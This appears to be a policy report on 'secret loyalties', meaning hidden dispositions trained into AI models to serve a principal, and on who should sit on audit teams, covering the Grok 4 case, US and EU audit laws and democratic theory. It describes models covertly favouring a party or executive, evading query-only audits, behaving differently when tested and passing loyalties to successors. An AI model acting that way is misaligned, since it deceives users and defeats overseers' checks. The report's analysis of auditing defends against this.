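# Which factions get a seat on a politically balanced AI audit team

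## Secret loyalties and the idea of auditors from rival factions

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately builds into an AI model to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal, without telling the people who use or oversee the model. The principal can be a person, a party, a company or a state. A loyalty audit is a check of a model, its training data or its code for such a disposition. Several researchers and think tanks now want such audits, preferably by people independent of the developer. Another idea is to draw the auditors from rival political factions, on the theory that a party's opponents will search hardest for hidden favours to that party. A faction here is any organised group with political interests of its own, including parties and their wings, governments, movements and civil-society groups.

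The term "secret loyalty" is recent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines it much as above and gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of principals. The paper contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a directive in a developer's published specification for its model. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to an overt loyalty because they know about it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, describes secret loyalties as varying in when they activate (from a single narrow trigger to any context the model judges relevant) and in what the model then does (from one fixed action to whatever it judges useful to the principal).

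Suppose staff at a transport department use a drafting assistant for briefings and ask it to summarise two plans for bus fares, one from a senator called Ames and one from her opponent, Brandt. Both summaries are accurate, but the summary of Ames's plan starts with its benefits and ends with its cost, while Brandt's plan gets the reverse. This happens week after week because somebody at the developer trained the model to favour Ames, who is the principal. No single briefing would strike a reader as odd. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn of nearly the same situation, with a foreign adversary in Ames's place.

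Researchers disagree somewhat about how close the threat is. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "secret loyalty" for a model that schemes for its principal in any situation, without a trigger, and they think current models lack the awareness and agency for that. Their assessment may soon be out of date, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour during it. Kwon and colleagues use the phrase more broadly. They report that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into models whose weights anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade auditors who can only question the model. The drafting assistant doesn't need to scheme, so it is feasible on either account.

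*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers as a reason for doubt that training is messy and a model may learn something other than what its trainer intended. Researchers who trained models only on insecure code ended up with models that endorsed violence. A clumsily trained loyalty might likewise affect a model's unrelated behavior and be noticed. That seems a better reason to doubt elaborate loyalties than to doubt a modest tilt in briefings.

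What an auditor can find depends on the access level. An auditor may see only the model's answers, or also its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour), training data and code. With answers only, an auditor of the drafting assistant could swap the names Ames and Brandt in a thousand requests and compare the results. That test would probably miss a tilt that appears only in the month before a vote, but an auditor with the training data might find the examples that taught it to the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* cites an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had weights and training data. Most outside auditors have neither. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they typically work through the same public interface as any paying developer.

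### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users caught Grok 4, a widely used model from Elon Musk's company xAI, favouring Musk's views without disclosing it, though nobody has shown that xAI intended this. Within days of the model's launch, they noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a contentious question. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its displayed reasoning showed a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and it then answered "Israel".

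Others saw the same pattern. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one Grok 4 answer on Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports a similar result when the news agency asked whether humans should colonise Mars. A question about the best type of mango did not prompt a search for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

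Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources from all sides. Grok 4 also repeated the prompt to anyone who asked, so it would be an odd place to hide an instruction. Small changes in wording made a large difference. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison table. Results also varied between runs. Another user reported that the model had searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

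xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, and so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt that told the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, The Decoder reports, it had also promised a fix to the underlying model.

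xAI's account fits what Willison saw, and the habit was more likely accidental than intended. But outsiders could not establish the cause, because they had no training data to inspect and xAI had not released the technical description that its competitors routinely publish with a model. A secret loyalty, by definition, requires somebody's intention, and a model's answers are poor evidence of intention. Grok 4's habit was also easy to notice because anyone could read its searches on the screen.

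A model can favour a party without being secretly loyal to anyone. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, treats this as a failure to match voters with parties. The other 13 parties would still have had good reason to want the chatbots examined.

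### Who picks the auditors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes an early and detailed case for loyalty audits. They worry that a very small group could seize power using AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. They consider executives at a leading developer the most likely source of a secret loyalty. Once AI systems do most AI research, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until a loyal system reached the military. Few people, if any, would be in a position to notice.

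Developers have since moved some way towards the automation this story requires. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that AI agents write over 90% of the code that the developer Anthropic merges, and that people at frontier companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. Their own concern is AI systems that escape control, not plotting executives, but fewer human eyes would help either. (People still make the consequential decisions about research direction and release.)

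The Forethought report recommends that developers give auditors comprehensive access to model internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and relevant logs. Third-party auditors are preferable, according to the report, because they limit conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its internal teams could do the deep audit while outsiders do a shallower one. In that case, the auditors with the most access would work for the executives whom the report treats as the main suspects.

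Outside auditors have their own reasons to be lenient if the developer picks them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the crash of 2008. Banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency balked at giving a top grade, the bank went to a more compliant one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He argues that the hope of future access also influences present findings, though he does not show that the job talks changed any result. Friendly relations may bias auditors as much as money does. The law professor Lilian Edwards, in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), calls giving auditors desks inside the company "an absolute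 recipe for cultural capture".

A loyalty audit has a difficulty that other AI audits don't, because the person who hires the auditors may be the principal. The seriousness of this problem depends on who is suspected. A developer has strong reason to look for a loyalty planted by a foreign intelligence service, but much less reason to look for one that serves its own chief executive. Letting the government choose the auditors would not obviously help. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a federal review by intelligence officials, under the influence of the technology companies, would be no better than relying on executives. Such a review could be worse if the suspected principal is the head of state.

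### What a rival brings

A rival is a faction that would lose if the model served the suspected principal, and so has reason to look for the loyalty. Probably as important, a rival knows where to look. Kwon and colleagues note that secret loyalties target specific principals, which gives defenders a place to start, but this only helps an auditor who has the right principal in mind. Brandt's staff would think to swap Ames and Brandt right away, while an auditor who has never heard of the quarrel over bus fares would not.

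The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Donald Trump, gives a small example. In late 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn asked one of Google's models about herself, and it invented criminal allegations against her. Google pulled the model from its product shortly afterwards. Blackburn asked the question and was also the person the false answer could harm. Nothing in the case suggests a secret loyalty, and the institute is not a neutral source.

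The same motive can produce false alarms. Brandt's party gains from an accusation against Ames whether or not it is true, and among a thousand pairs of briefings, some will favour Ames by chance. Auditors from Ames's party, with the same access, could rerun the test and point this out, which is a reason to seat both parties. Rivals may also agree not to report each other's models if each has a favourable one to protect. Auditors need technical skill as well as motive, so a party wastes its seat if it sends a loyal press officer to read training code.

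### Four powers over a seat

The inclusion rule says which factions may send auditors, and the rule-writer is the person or body that sets or can change it. People who say that a party "is represented" on an audit tend to run together four separate powers:

- Writing the inclusion rule. A rule that admits every party with at least 10% of the seats in parliament lets in a party with 10% and shuts out one with 9%.
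- Naming the individuals. A faction may choose its own auditor, or someone else may choose a member of that faction who suits them better.
- Vetoing or removing them. This can happen openly, by dismissal, or quietly, when nobody invites an awkward auditor back.
- Setting the access level. Two auditors on the same team may see very different things.

Suppose a law gives each of the two largest parties one auditor, and Brandt's party names a capable security engineer. The party has a seat and one of the four powers. Ames's party controls the legislature, so it can rewrite the rule, and it appoints the team's chair, who may dismiss any member for misconduct. The developer lets party auditors see only the model's answers. The engineer runs her thousand pairs, finds nothing and signs the report. Newspapers then write that both parties have cleared the model. The developer can refuse if she asks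 for the training data, and the chair can remove her if she complains in public. Brandt's party might have been better off without the seat, because its auditor has now vouched for an audit that could not have found the loyalty.

This division of powers already matters for auditors without party backing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The company could, according to Krywko, redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. That access is generous by current standards, but the company sets it. Writing the rule is probably the strongest of the four powers, because whoever writes it can also decide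 who holds the other three.

A short search found calls for independent loyalty audits but no law or developer that seats rival factions on one, which is weak evidence that none exists. Some proposals come close. The Forethought report recommends that developers share information about their models and safeguards with legislators, including "multiple people from all major parties", but the parties would read the audits rather than conduct them. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deborah Raji calls for qualified representatives to question AI systems on behalf of the communities those systems affect. These auditors would represent a side, though not necessarily a political party. In the United States, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have sponsored a bill that relies on independent verification bodies. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable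 truth behind AI debate* calls the bill bipartisan, referring to its sponsors rather than to the makeup of those bodies.

The word "major" in "all major parties" already limits who gets a seat. That limit may look harmless in a country with two large parties, but in the Netherlands, where the chatbot test alone included 15, someone would have to decide which parties count as major. The same person might also have to decide whether a foreign government, a movement in exile, or the wing of Ames's own party that wants her gone counts as a rival.

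## Who chooses the auditors of AI models now

At the end of 2026, the company that builds an AI model usually chooses who audits it. Governments have started to write rules on who qualifies, but the rules mainly aim to exclude auditors with a financial stake in the developer and hardly cover party membership. A rival faction that wanted to check a model for a secret loyalty would have to persuade the developer, or the government in power, to give it access.

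### Auditors whom the developer hires

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four layers of control that each company promises: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

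The accord has no rule on who may audit. According to the National Law Review, it sets no qualifications for auditors and no standard of independence. It also doesn't provide for the government to select or approve auditors, and companies don't have to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour. (Her firm sells AI audits, so it would probably gain from stricter standards.) The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so if those meetings produce a rule on who may audit, the audited companies will have written it.

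The board committee might help a little when the suspected principal is the chief executive. Outside directors have less reason than he does to want a lenient auditor, and they could insist on hiring the auditor themselves. But the accord doesn't require that, and it doesn't specify what the committee should do when an auditor finds something serious.

OpenAI has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Anthropic plans to do the same. Each company decides which evaluators to invite and presumably which to dismiss, and neither has offered a seat to a political party.

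In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the federal government examines frontier models before their release. Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a coalition of advocacy groups, urged the White House to publish the scheme's framework and objected to a confidential process. If an opposition party doesn't know how the government picks the reviewers or what they test, it has little basis for complaining that they are partisan.

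In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under four senior administration officials and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Crowell & Moring, he said it should work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Democratic Party is not on the list, and the groups that are on it will be consulted but not given access to a model.

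### A government licence for auditors

The main bill in Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a developer's auditor to hold a federal licence. Its heaviest requirements would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization" for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the eligibility rules, grant the licences and revoke them. Grounds for revocation include a misleading audit plan, a loss of independence, and a failure to catch inadequate safeguards.

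The developer would still choose among the licensed firms. The bill sets no minimum term for an engagement, so unless the Under Secretary's regulations prevented it, a developer could apparently switch to a more lenient auditor, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Smaller developers, with at least $1 billion in AI spending, would hire an auditor every year, but that auditor would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other.

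The licensed auditor could demand access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs, and would have to describe in its report any material limit on that access.

The bill requires auditors to show independence from the AI industry but not from the White House, and its auditing provisions do not mention party balance. The president appoints the Secretary of Commerce, who would appoint the Under Secretary, who would license the auditors. The bill defines the new office in one sentence, which gives its holder no fixed term or protection from dismissal. A LessWrong post makes a similar complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

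Commerce would also have considerable power over the companies that hire these auditors. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) says the Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The developer could challenge the order in court, but a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the department may prefer an auditor the department likes.

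In November 2026, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions on chip exports (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The inquiry has not established that they did, and a spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the case at issue. But a party that already distrusts Commerce's decisions on chips is unlikely to trust its choice of auditors.

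A bigger limitation is that these auditors would assess "catastrophic risk" rather than look for secret loyalties. The bill defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed something like a crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A drafting assistant that puts Senator Ames's benefits before her costs would not meet this definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a model that quietly helped a president within the law.

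One provision could catch some loyalties by requiring developers to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights, usually within 72 hours. This duty would apply if a foreign agent planted a loyalty by altering the weights, but probably not if a chief executive ordered the same change, because the company would have authorised it.

State attorneys general are the closest thing to a partisan check in the bill. They could opt in to receive the auditors' reports and could sue developers for penalties, but they would not choose the auditors or the audit questions. A federal suit over the same violations would also put theirs on hold. Most attorneys general are elected party politicians, and a president's opponents nearly always hold some of these offices. In November 2026, Democrats gained the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. An attorney general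 who suspected that a developer had redacted too much could ask for a review, but the Under Secretary would decide it.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, since a loyal system could pass on its loyalty this way. Any version that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the old Congress.

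### State laws and the European panel

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois among the bill's targets. Crowell & Moring single out Illinois, whose law is SB 315, as a state that requires safety audits. They also report that California enacted laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

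Two Californian bills proposed different ways to choose auditors in their 2025 drafts, which may differ from later versions. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 would have had auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. An open register is hard for one faction to skew against its rivals, because anyone who meets the conditions can join, but joining doesn't give an auditor access to a model. Designation can carry real authority, and when it does, it matters a great deal who designates. In California that would have been an elected Democrat, at a time when Democrats also held the governorship and the legislature.

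The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the EU's AI Office to risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects them for their expertise and their independence from AI providers. It must ensure fair representation by gender and geography, but the Act does not require balance between political parties, and members do not represent their countries' governments or opposition parties. The Commission may also appoint experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a model on its behalf, and can request access to the model, including its source code. If a model were suspected of secretly serving the Commission, the Commission would therefore have chosen the experts investigating it.

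The table sets these powers side by side. Where an arrangement doesn't deal with removal, the entry gives the likely practice.

| Arrangement | Who writes the eligibility rule | Who names the auditors | Who can remove them | Party balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies, if anyone | The company | The company | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company | The company | None |
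| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer, from licensed firms | Under Secretary, by revoking the licence; the developer, by changing firms | None |
| EU scientific panel | EU lawmakers and the Commission | The Commission | The Commission, under its own rules | None; gender and geography instead |

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most direct argument against leaving such checks to the executive branch. It says that Commerce's testing centre, the National Security Agency and the military have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but not for one that favours the president or his officials. Yet the foundation finds no institution outside the executive branch able to do the work, and the government classifies its evaluations.

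On this account, a model could favour the executive even if no one orders it to. The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies bring antitrust cases and decide which products the government may buy. A company in that position may guess what the administration would like. The foundation adds that officials who have access to a model to check it also have a chance to shape it.

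The Biden White House set a precedent when it pressed social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ruling on the merits. More recently, in November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, and the board indicated that it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him within days, after Trump had lobbied the directors. Neither episode involved tampering with a model, but both make it easier to believe that a White House would pressure a technology company and that the company might give in.

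The argument about motive is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, career staff at these agencies don't necessarily share the president's interests, and some might check a model for loyalty to him if they could. Second, the executive is a dependable check on developers only while the president and the developer are not allies. If they are allies, neither has much reason to look for a model's loyalty to the other.

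The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the legislature's audit agency, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report its findings to Congress, in public where possible. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial models that congressional staff already use. The foundation thinks developers might welcome this because, if an official asked for a favour, they could say that outsiders would find it. But the researchers would find it only if they had the models' weights and training data, which they mostly lack.

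The GAO is also closer to the president than the proposal implies. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends candidates. The fifteen-year term and the rule that the president cannot dismiss the holder alone protect a sitting Comptroller General well, but they do less to limit the president's influence over the appointment. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and the Senate. The FRONTIER Act does require the GAO to report annually on licensed auditors' independence, but again only their independence from the AI industry.

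### When one party holds both branches

An evaluator that answers to Congress is a rival to the president only if his opponents have some power there. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026. Just before the November 2026 elections, they had 53 of the 100 senators and a House majority of 218 to 212, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026). If Congress had appointed auditors by majority vote in those years, Trump's party could have chosen everyone who checked AI models for loyalty to him. Some Republicans would have been keen auditors, perhaps keener than most Democrats, but a majority leader who depends on the president's supporters is unlikely to appoint the president's critics.

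Many American commissions avoid a straight vote by letting the majority and minority leaders in each chamber name members. Under this method, the midterm results would let Democratic leaders name the majority's members in both chambers. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House minority, is set to become Speaker in January. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, will go from minority to majority leader.

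On a six-member audit board, each majority leader might name two members and each minority leader one, with the Speaker counted as the majority leader in the House. In 2026 such a board would have had four Republican appointees and two Democratic ones. If all seats came up again with the new Congress, it would have four Democratic appointees and two Republican ones from January 2027, even if the rule and the models stayed the same. If a majority of the board decides which models to examine, a Republican president would go from friendly auditors to hostile ones. A Democratic president who took office in 2029 with a Democratic Congress would get friendly auditors again. The board would therefore be weakest when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, which is also when a model's loyalty to the president would be most dangerous.

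Giving all four leaders one or two appointments each would keep the board split two to two or four to four whoever won, and elections would change only which leader made which appointment. But an evenly split board can deadlock over whether to demand training data or publish a finding. Fixed terms longer than two years would slow the handover to a new majority, which would protect honest and partisan auditors alike. Neither change would help anyone outside the two parties' leaderships. Chris Van Hollen, Schumer's opponent for the leadership, had backed a joint congressional committee on AI, and under this system his supporters would depend on Schumer to appoint one of them.

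Timing is also a problem. A party has most reason to create such a board when it holds Congress and its opponent is president, but the president can veto the law. Trump keeps that power after 3 January, when House control changes hands, as Hindustan Times notes in *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026). An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A party that controls both Congress and the presidency can pass the law easily but has little reason to want it.

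Committee chairs can move sooner, because a subpoena needs no presidential signature. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would have to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. If a committee obtained a developer's training records and hired engineers to read them, the result would be close to a loyalty audit by a political rival. But only one party would control the audit, because the majority controls the subpoenas. Under a Democratic majority, Republicans who suspected a model of favouring Democrats would have to ask Democrats to investigate.

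### Panels with members from both parties

Some proposals call for members from both sides without settling who would appoint them. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan commission that would advise on legislation, not inspect AI models, and would make its first report within six months. She would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts. She doesn't specify who would choose the former officials or the public interest groups, the seats that a rule-writer could most easily fill with allies. One of her models, the 9/11 Commission, had ten members, and the law allowed no more than five from either party.

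House members launched a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026, with two Democrats and one Republican as co-chairs. Lau and colleagues report that it intends to assess why AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Members join by choice, so there is no eligibility rule to manipulate. The caucus plans to rely on members' contacts in industry and government, and a developer can decline to answer its questions.

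The nearest working example of a politically balanced audit team is at Forum AI, a private company founded by the former television journalist Campbell Brown. It recruits well-known people from both parties to help judge how AI models answer questions on politics and other contested subjects. They include Antony Blinken, secretary of state under Joe Biden, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House. Such a panel could be good at noticing slanted answers, because each side knows which omissions would annoy its own voters. But the panel does not examine a model's weights or training data for a secret loyalty.

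Forum AI also picked the members itself. Blinken and McCarthy have party backgrounds, but neither party chose them or can replace them. This matters for Republicans because eight House Republicans joined the Democrats to remove McCarthy as Speaker in October 2023, and people who sympathised with the eight may not feel that the panel includes anyone from their side.

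## Theory: what makes a group a rival

Suppose the eight House Republicans who voted to remove McCarthy asked for their own seat on an audit team. Someone would have to decide whether they count as a faction separate from their party. If this were put to a vote, the result would depend on who voted. The eight would say yes, most other Republicans might say no, and Democrats might choose whichever answer would embarrass Republicans more. Voting on who may take part requires first deciding who votes, which political theorists call the boundary problem.

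### A decision before the first vote

According to Song's *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (2012), the political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and argued that democratic theory cannot solve it. If the people affected by a decision should make it, someone must first decide who is affected. If that earlier decision should also be democratic, someone must first decide who is affected by it, and so on without end.

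*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) uses Northern Ireland as an example. A treaty on its future could be put to the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic together. An old-style Unionist would consider the United Kingdom the obvious electorate and an Irish nationalist would call that gerrymandering, though both could be committed democrats.

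The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should decide for itself who counts as a member, and that a society could exclude women or religious dissenters and still be a democracy. Dahl objected that Britain would then have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Someone who applied Schumpeter's view to audits would have to accept any inclusion rule that a legislature passed, even one that seated only the governing party.

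Some philosophers think the regress is less serious than it looks. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) separate three versions of the problem and argue that each has a solution. For Arrhenius, whether a decision affects someone depends on that person's interests and the decision's consequences, so settling this doesn't require a vote. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, answers that even if everyone accepts a standard, someone has to apply it and rule on the hard cases, which is unavoidably political.

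For audits, Theuns seems right. A law could give a seat to "every faction that the model could harm", and Arrhenius could correctly say that there is a fact about which factions those are. But an official would still have to decide whether the eight Republicans qualify, and that official would answer to someone else. In practice, this regress ends with whoever writes the rule.

### What three replies imply for foreigners and small minorities

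One reply is to include everyone whom a decision affects. Arrhenius imagines that the US government plans a nuclear test in the atmosphere and holds a referendum on the site. The fallout would harm Americans if the test took place over the Nevada desert, but the wind would carry all of it into Mexico if the test took place next to the border. Americans vote for the border site. If only citizens count, nothing is wrong with this vote, which suggests that citizenship is the wrong criterion. Under the affected principle, Mexicans get a say, and so does a small minority, however few votes it has.

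But the principle lets in almost everybody. Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that it is circular to include only the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on who takes part. He therefore included everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, and accepted that this is virtually the whole world. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that in an ideal world anyone could have a vote, but there would be limits on what people could vote about.

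Weighting votes by what people have at stake doesn't shrink the electorate much, and Song points out that it could give Latin Americans more say than US citizens over some American trade decisions. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also discuss a proposal that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. In such an audit scheme, a small language minority could use all its voting power on the model that handles welfare claims. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that the principle can also exclude groups. A large party with no coastal voters might lose its seat on the audit of a model that allocates fishing permits.

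Another reply includes only those who are subject to the power in question. In theory, this is narrower than the affected principle. People downwind of a foreign factory suffer from its smoke, but the foreign government does not command them, so they would have no vote. But Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, so those foreigners should have a say in them. Song thinks the principle ends up nearly as inclusive as the affected principle, since a powerful state threatens people all over the world with force.

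Applied to models, this test would at least separate some foreigners from others. If a visa office used a model to sort applications, foreign applicants would be subject to the model's judgments, so they would qualify. A foreign government that disliked how Ames's drafting assistant summarised trade policy would only be affected by the model, so it would not qualify. Resident minorities would qualify whether or not they were citizens.

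David Miller has suggested a compromise in which foreigners send representatives to speak to the legislature before it decides but get no vote. Song objects that this falls short of what the principle demands. Miller's compromise seems to suit audits better than laws, because a foreign government could report its suspicions and ask for particular tests without seeing the model's weights.

Song prefers to keep the existing boundaries of territorial states. She argues that democracy needs citizens with equal political power and some concern for each other, and that states are better placed to provide both than a worldwide electorate. Theuns also starts from existing states, because he thinks democracy earned its legitimacy by replacing autocratic rule over a particular population. He would include everyone permanently subject to the state's laws, which covers many residents who aren't citizens.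 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view that keeps borders roughly as they are unless there is a pressing reason to change them, such as serious injustice or a permanent minority concentrated in one region.

For an audit team, the equivalent would be to seat the parties already in parliament and let those left out appeal. Foreigners would have no seat and would depend on their governments to negotiate for them, as Canada can negotiate with the United States over acid rain. Minorities too small to win a seat in parliament would have to appeal successfully, and those that lose every election would have the strongest case. Someone would have to hear the appeals. *Boundary assembly* proposes a separate assembly, more independent of electoral politics, to decide who belongs to a political community, but doesn't claim that this solves the boundary problem.

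All three replies are mainly about individuals, but seats on an audit team go to factions. A minority that makes up 2% of the population may have three organisations that are hostile to each other. Showing that its members deserve a say doesn't settle which organisation should represent them.

### An audit looks for a fact

A loyalty audit is meant to establish a fact, unlike a parliament, which decides what people must do. Some supporters of democracy value voting mainly because it tends to produce right answers. Arrhenius notes that for them, the natural test of who should be included is competence, not whether a decision affects someone. The French mathematician Condorcet showed that if independent voters are each right more often than not, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote.

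A loyalty audit can succeed even if only one auditor finds the training examples that taught the drafting assistant to favour Ames, as long as that auditor can show them to the others. The best reason to seat a faction is therefore that it would look where the others wouldn't.

One of the main objections to the affected principle is weaker when the principle is applied to an audit team. Song and Theuns both complain that it calls for a new electorate for every decision, and Theuns adds that nobody would know which laws bound them. Nobody has to obey an audit team, so its membership could change from one model to the next without causing that confusion. But each change would give the rule-writer another chance to pick favourable members.

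Besides finding the loyalty, the audit has to produce a result people believe, and a faction with no seat has less reason to believe a clean report. The affected principle therefore keeps some force here, though a seat may not be necessary. Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that, historically, limits on arbitrary rule and some accountability of the sovereign came long before votes for all. An audit resembles those early steps more than an election, and a foreign government or a small movement could contribute to it without having a vote.

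### Five tests for a rival

Nobody can directly observe whether a faction would lose if the model served the suspected principal, so an inclusion rule has to use a proxy measure, and five are worth considering.

The simplest test is legal status, which would seat registered parties and perhaps recognised states or incorporated associations. An official can check it in a minute, and nobody has to judge motives. It works best where independent courts supervise the register. But if registration is cheap, friends of the principal can register several parties and claim a seat for each, and if it is expensive, real opponents may not manage it. The test is worst where the government controls the register, because it would seat the licensed opposition, the parties that an authoritarian government permits because they don't threaten its rule, and shut out the party it has banned. It also misses factions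 that have no legal status of their own, such as the wing of Ames's party that wants her gone.

An advantage of using electoral size is that, in a country with fair elections, a rule-writer can't easily invent support for a friendly party. Large parties can also usually afford a capable engineer. But size is a poor guide to motive. The governing party's reliable partner may have 30% of the vote and its fiercest critic only 3%. A threshold is also easy to manipulate, because whoever sets it usually knows the last election's results. Foreign governments and civil-society groups would never qualify, because they have no vote share.

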